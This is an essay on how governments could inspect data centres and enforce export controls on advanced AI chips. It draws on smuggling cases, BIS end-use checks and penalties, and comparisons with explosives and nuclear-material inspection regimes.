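An inspector can account for every chip in a data centre without learning who uses them. In 2025, four Chinese engineers reportedly flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, each carrying tens of terabytes. Their employer had rented 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre. Shilov, in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*, puts the total at 2,400 GPUs at most, and an inspector counting them would have found none missing.

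If those GPUs were H100s, their total processing performance (TPP) was about 38 million, more than three times the threshold in the American rule of November 2026. Network records might not have revealed the customer, because the data arrived in luggage, so the rental contract and bills were better records to check.

An inspector therefore needs to be able to trace records from servers to customers and from customers to servers. In the data hall, the inspector could pick a server, ask who used it on a particular day, and follow the answer through the scheduling log and the bill to the customer's identity documents. The inspector could also pick a customer from the records in the office and find the machines it used. If the customer is a reseller, the inspector can't trace use beyond it without also seeing the reseller's records.

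Investigators can also use records to find chips that no inspector has seen. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters read filings in which a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan. They looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database, which identified Gigabyte as the maker, according to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. A second company at the same site disclosed 32 servers containing H200s but left out the serial numbers, so the reporters could not look them up.

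### How often inspectors visit explosives stores and nuclear sites

American law requires ATF to inspect each licensee's explosives storage at least once every three years, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* suggests that the agency roughly meets this requirement. It made 3,304 compliance inspections that year, when 8,955 explosives licences and permits were active. By comparison, it inspected about one in 15 holders of firearms licences.

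Inspectors found no violations in 83% of the explosives inspections and recommended revoking a licence after only six. The most common violation was recording stock late or inaccurately, with 703 instances, compared with 90 of unlawful storage. Much of an explosives inspector's work therefore already involves comparing records with goods, as a compute inspector's would.

Nuclear sites are inspected far more often. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation assigns an inspector to each licensed site, and its regular reports on an operating power station typically list several inspections within a few months. It can do this because it oversees fewer than 40 sites. Malaysia, with 55 operating data centres, would need about 18 visits a year to match the American rate for explosives inspections, and a small team could manage several times that.

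### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its method resembles a bank reconciliation. The operator of a plant reports its opening stock, adds what arrived, subtracts what left and compares the result with a new measurement of the stock:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

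Nuclear inspectors check a plant's records, count and weigh a random sample of its material, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. In plants that handle powders and liquids, small measurement errors mean that the recorded and measured amounts rarely match exactly. Chips are easier to account for because each is a separate item with a serial number, so any difference between the records and the count needs an explanation.

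The IAEA also bases the frequency of its checks on how quickly someone could turn the nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium. A regulator worried about secret training should likewise consider how long a run takes. If a run takes 90 days, an inspector who visits once a year might arrive nine months after it finished. Usage records would have to reach the regulator at least every few weeks, though physical counts could be less frequent.

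### American checks in other countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its own visits end-use checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year reports 1,840 of them in 73 countries, all but 54 made after the goods had shipped. The year before, BIS officers made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to the findings of a House bill on Congress.wiki. The checks cover every kind of controlled export, and the report's summary of them does not give the number that concerned chips or the number that found a problem.

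Export control officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. There were 11 of these officers in 2025 according to a bill summarised on Congress.wiki, and 12 according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Each averaged roughly 140 checks a year, which leaves one to two working days per check, including travel. That may be long enough to see that a machine tool is in the right factory, but not to test 59 servers and trace a cloud company's customers.

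BIS has asked for more staff and money. In June 2025 it planned to have 30 officers abroad, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 sought to add 40. The request was for $450 million, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more leads than they could handle. More money may not be enough, because few people know both export law and large computer systems, and GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

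Even with more officers, BIS would still need the host government's consent and the company's cooperation to inspect foreign sites. In China, BIS officers have to arrange visits through the commerce ministry, which has sometimes delayed them for long periods. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to pressure governments that block or delay inspections. If a host government prevents an inspection for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which requires suppliers to do extra checks and paperwork. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

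A cooperative host government can help inspectors a great deal, as when Singaporean authorities joined the visit to Megaspeed in June 2025. Washington has also asked Malaysia to ensure that imported GPUs reach local data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. But a government may have reasons to avoid close scrutiny. The unnamed buyer in the replica-server case is a Bangkok company important to Thailand's national AI effort, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). If they are right, a thorough inspection could damage the Thai government's plans.

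### Penalties under American export law

BIS can fine a company up to about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, without proving a crime. A person who deliberately breaks the law can face up to 20 years in prison for each offence. BIS can also ban a company from American exports or put it on the Entity List.

Two recent fines involved companies that supply the chip industry. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay BIS $95 million for exporting chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for exporting chip-making equipment to another company on the list. BIS says this was the statutory maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions. This implies that the shipments were worth about $126 million.

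BIS reports that combined civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Cadence's fine alone made up nearly nine-tenths of the 2025 civil total, so the increase is limited evidence about everyday enforcement.

BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, told Congress in February 2026 that the fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. A rough calculation supports him on smuggling. Suppose a dealer makes a 20% profit on a shipment and risks a fine of twice its value. The dealer should expect to lose money if the chance of a fine is above 10%. If buyers in China pay so much that the profit equals the shipment's original value, the chance has to be above 50%. With so few inspectors, finding more violations would probably deter smugglers better than a higher maximum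 fine. Prison adds to the risk only for people American police can reach, and one of the three defendants in the server case was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

It is also unclear how the maximum fine would apply to remote access. Suppose an operator in Japan wrongly lets a Chinese customer use another 100 H200s for a year. The maximum is $7 million if the transaction is valued at the price of the chips, at $35,000 each, but about $3.5 million if it is valued at the rent, at perhaps $2 an hour for each chip. BIS will have to choose between these valuations, and the operator may dispute its choice.

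For foreign companies, losing access to future chips may matter more than a fine. BIS normally refuses licences to supply companies on the Entity List, such as Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that BIS's listing of Megaspeed lacked a designation needed to cover chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, says that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips made there. Either way, the listing does not disable chips Megaspeed already has.

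None of these penalties applies to an American developer that trains a dangerous model on chips in the United States. The EU comes closer to penalizing such conduct, since its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that break its rules on general-purpose models.

### Auditors, suppliers and whistleblowers

Private auditors could make up for the shortage of officials, and they may know the equipment better. The risk is that they depend on the company they inspect. In the replica-server case, prosecutors say the manufacturer's own auditor missed one inspection because he was off site, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning the auditor, paying the fee from a charge on all operators, and having its own staff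 repeat a few audits.

Suppliers already visit their customers. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were where they should be. However, Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which is not a strong source, says that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in the data centres, and that Nvidia would not say whether stock in warehouses made up the difference. American officials had noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres. A supplier's report is more useful if it gives serial numbers and totals that someone else can check.

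Insiders may know things that no record shows, such as who really uses a reseller's account. In 2025, American senators proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. For a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be at least $25 million. Such a reward might tempt a warehouse worker to report replicas, but it might also attract false tips that investigators have no time to check. Rewards based on fines help less against reckless training, which may break no law. Employees who want to report such training mainly need protection from dismissal and lawsuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections among its ways of verifying what developers do.

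### Objections to inspection

Operators may fear that an inspector will steal secrets or plant a device. An inspector who can reach the machines holding a frontier model's weights is a security risk, but most checks do not need that access. The operator's staff can connect the equipment and search the logs while the inspector watches, and the inspector can check a chip's signature without seeing the customer's data. The operator could also move customers' work off a server before anyone opens it.

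Confidentiality is harder to protect because the inspector has to see who the customers are. The inspector could read customer files on site and take away only a note of which customers failed the check. Even then, governments would need criminal penalties for leaks and limits on passing the information to tax or intelligence agencies.

Governments may object to foreign officials inspecting sites on their territory. The host country's own inspectors could instead lead the visit, while foreign officials choose the sample and watch. The IAEA offers a precedent, since countries accept its inspections by agreement and can reject individual inspectors. However, its agreements took years to negotiate and rest on a treaty in which most countries had already given up nuclear weapons, and no comparable treaty limits AI.

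Rival governments might not accept even that arrangement. The UN board suggests doing the most sensitive work in neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. This would avoid sending inspectors into a rival's existing sites, but each government would have to trust that the other had no large cluster elsewhere.
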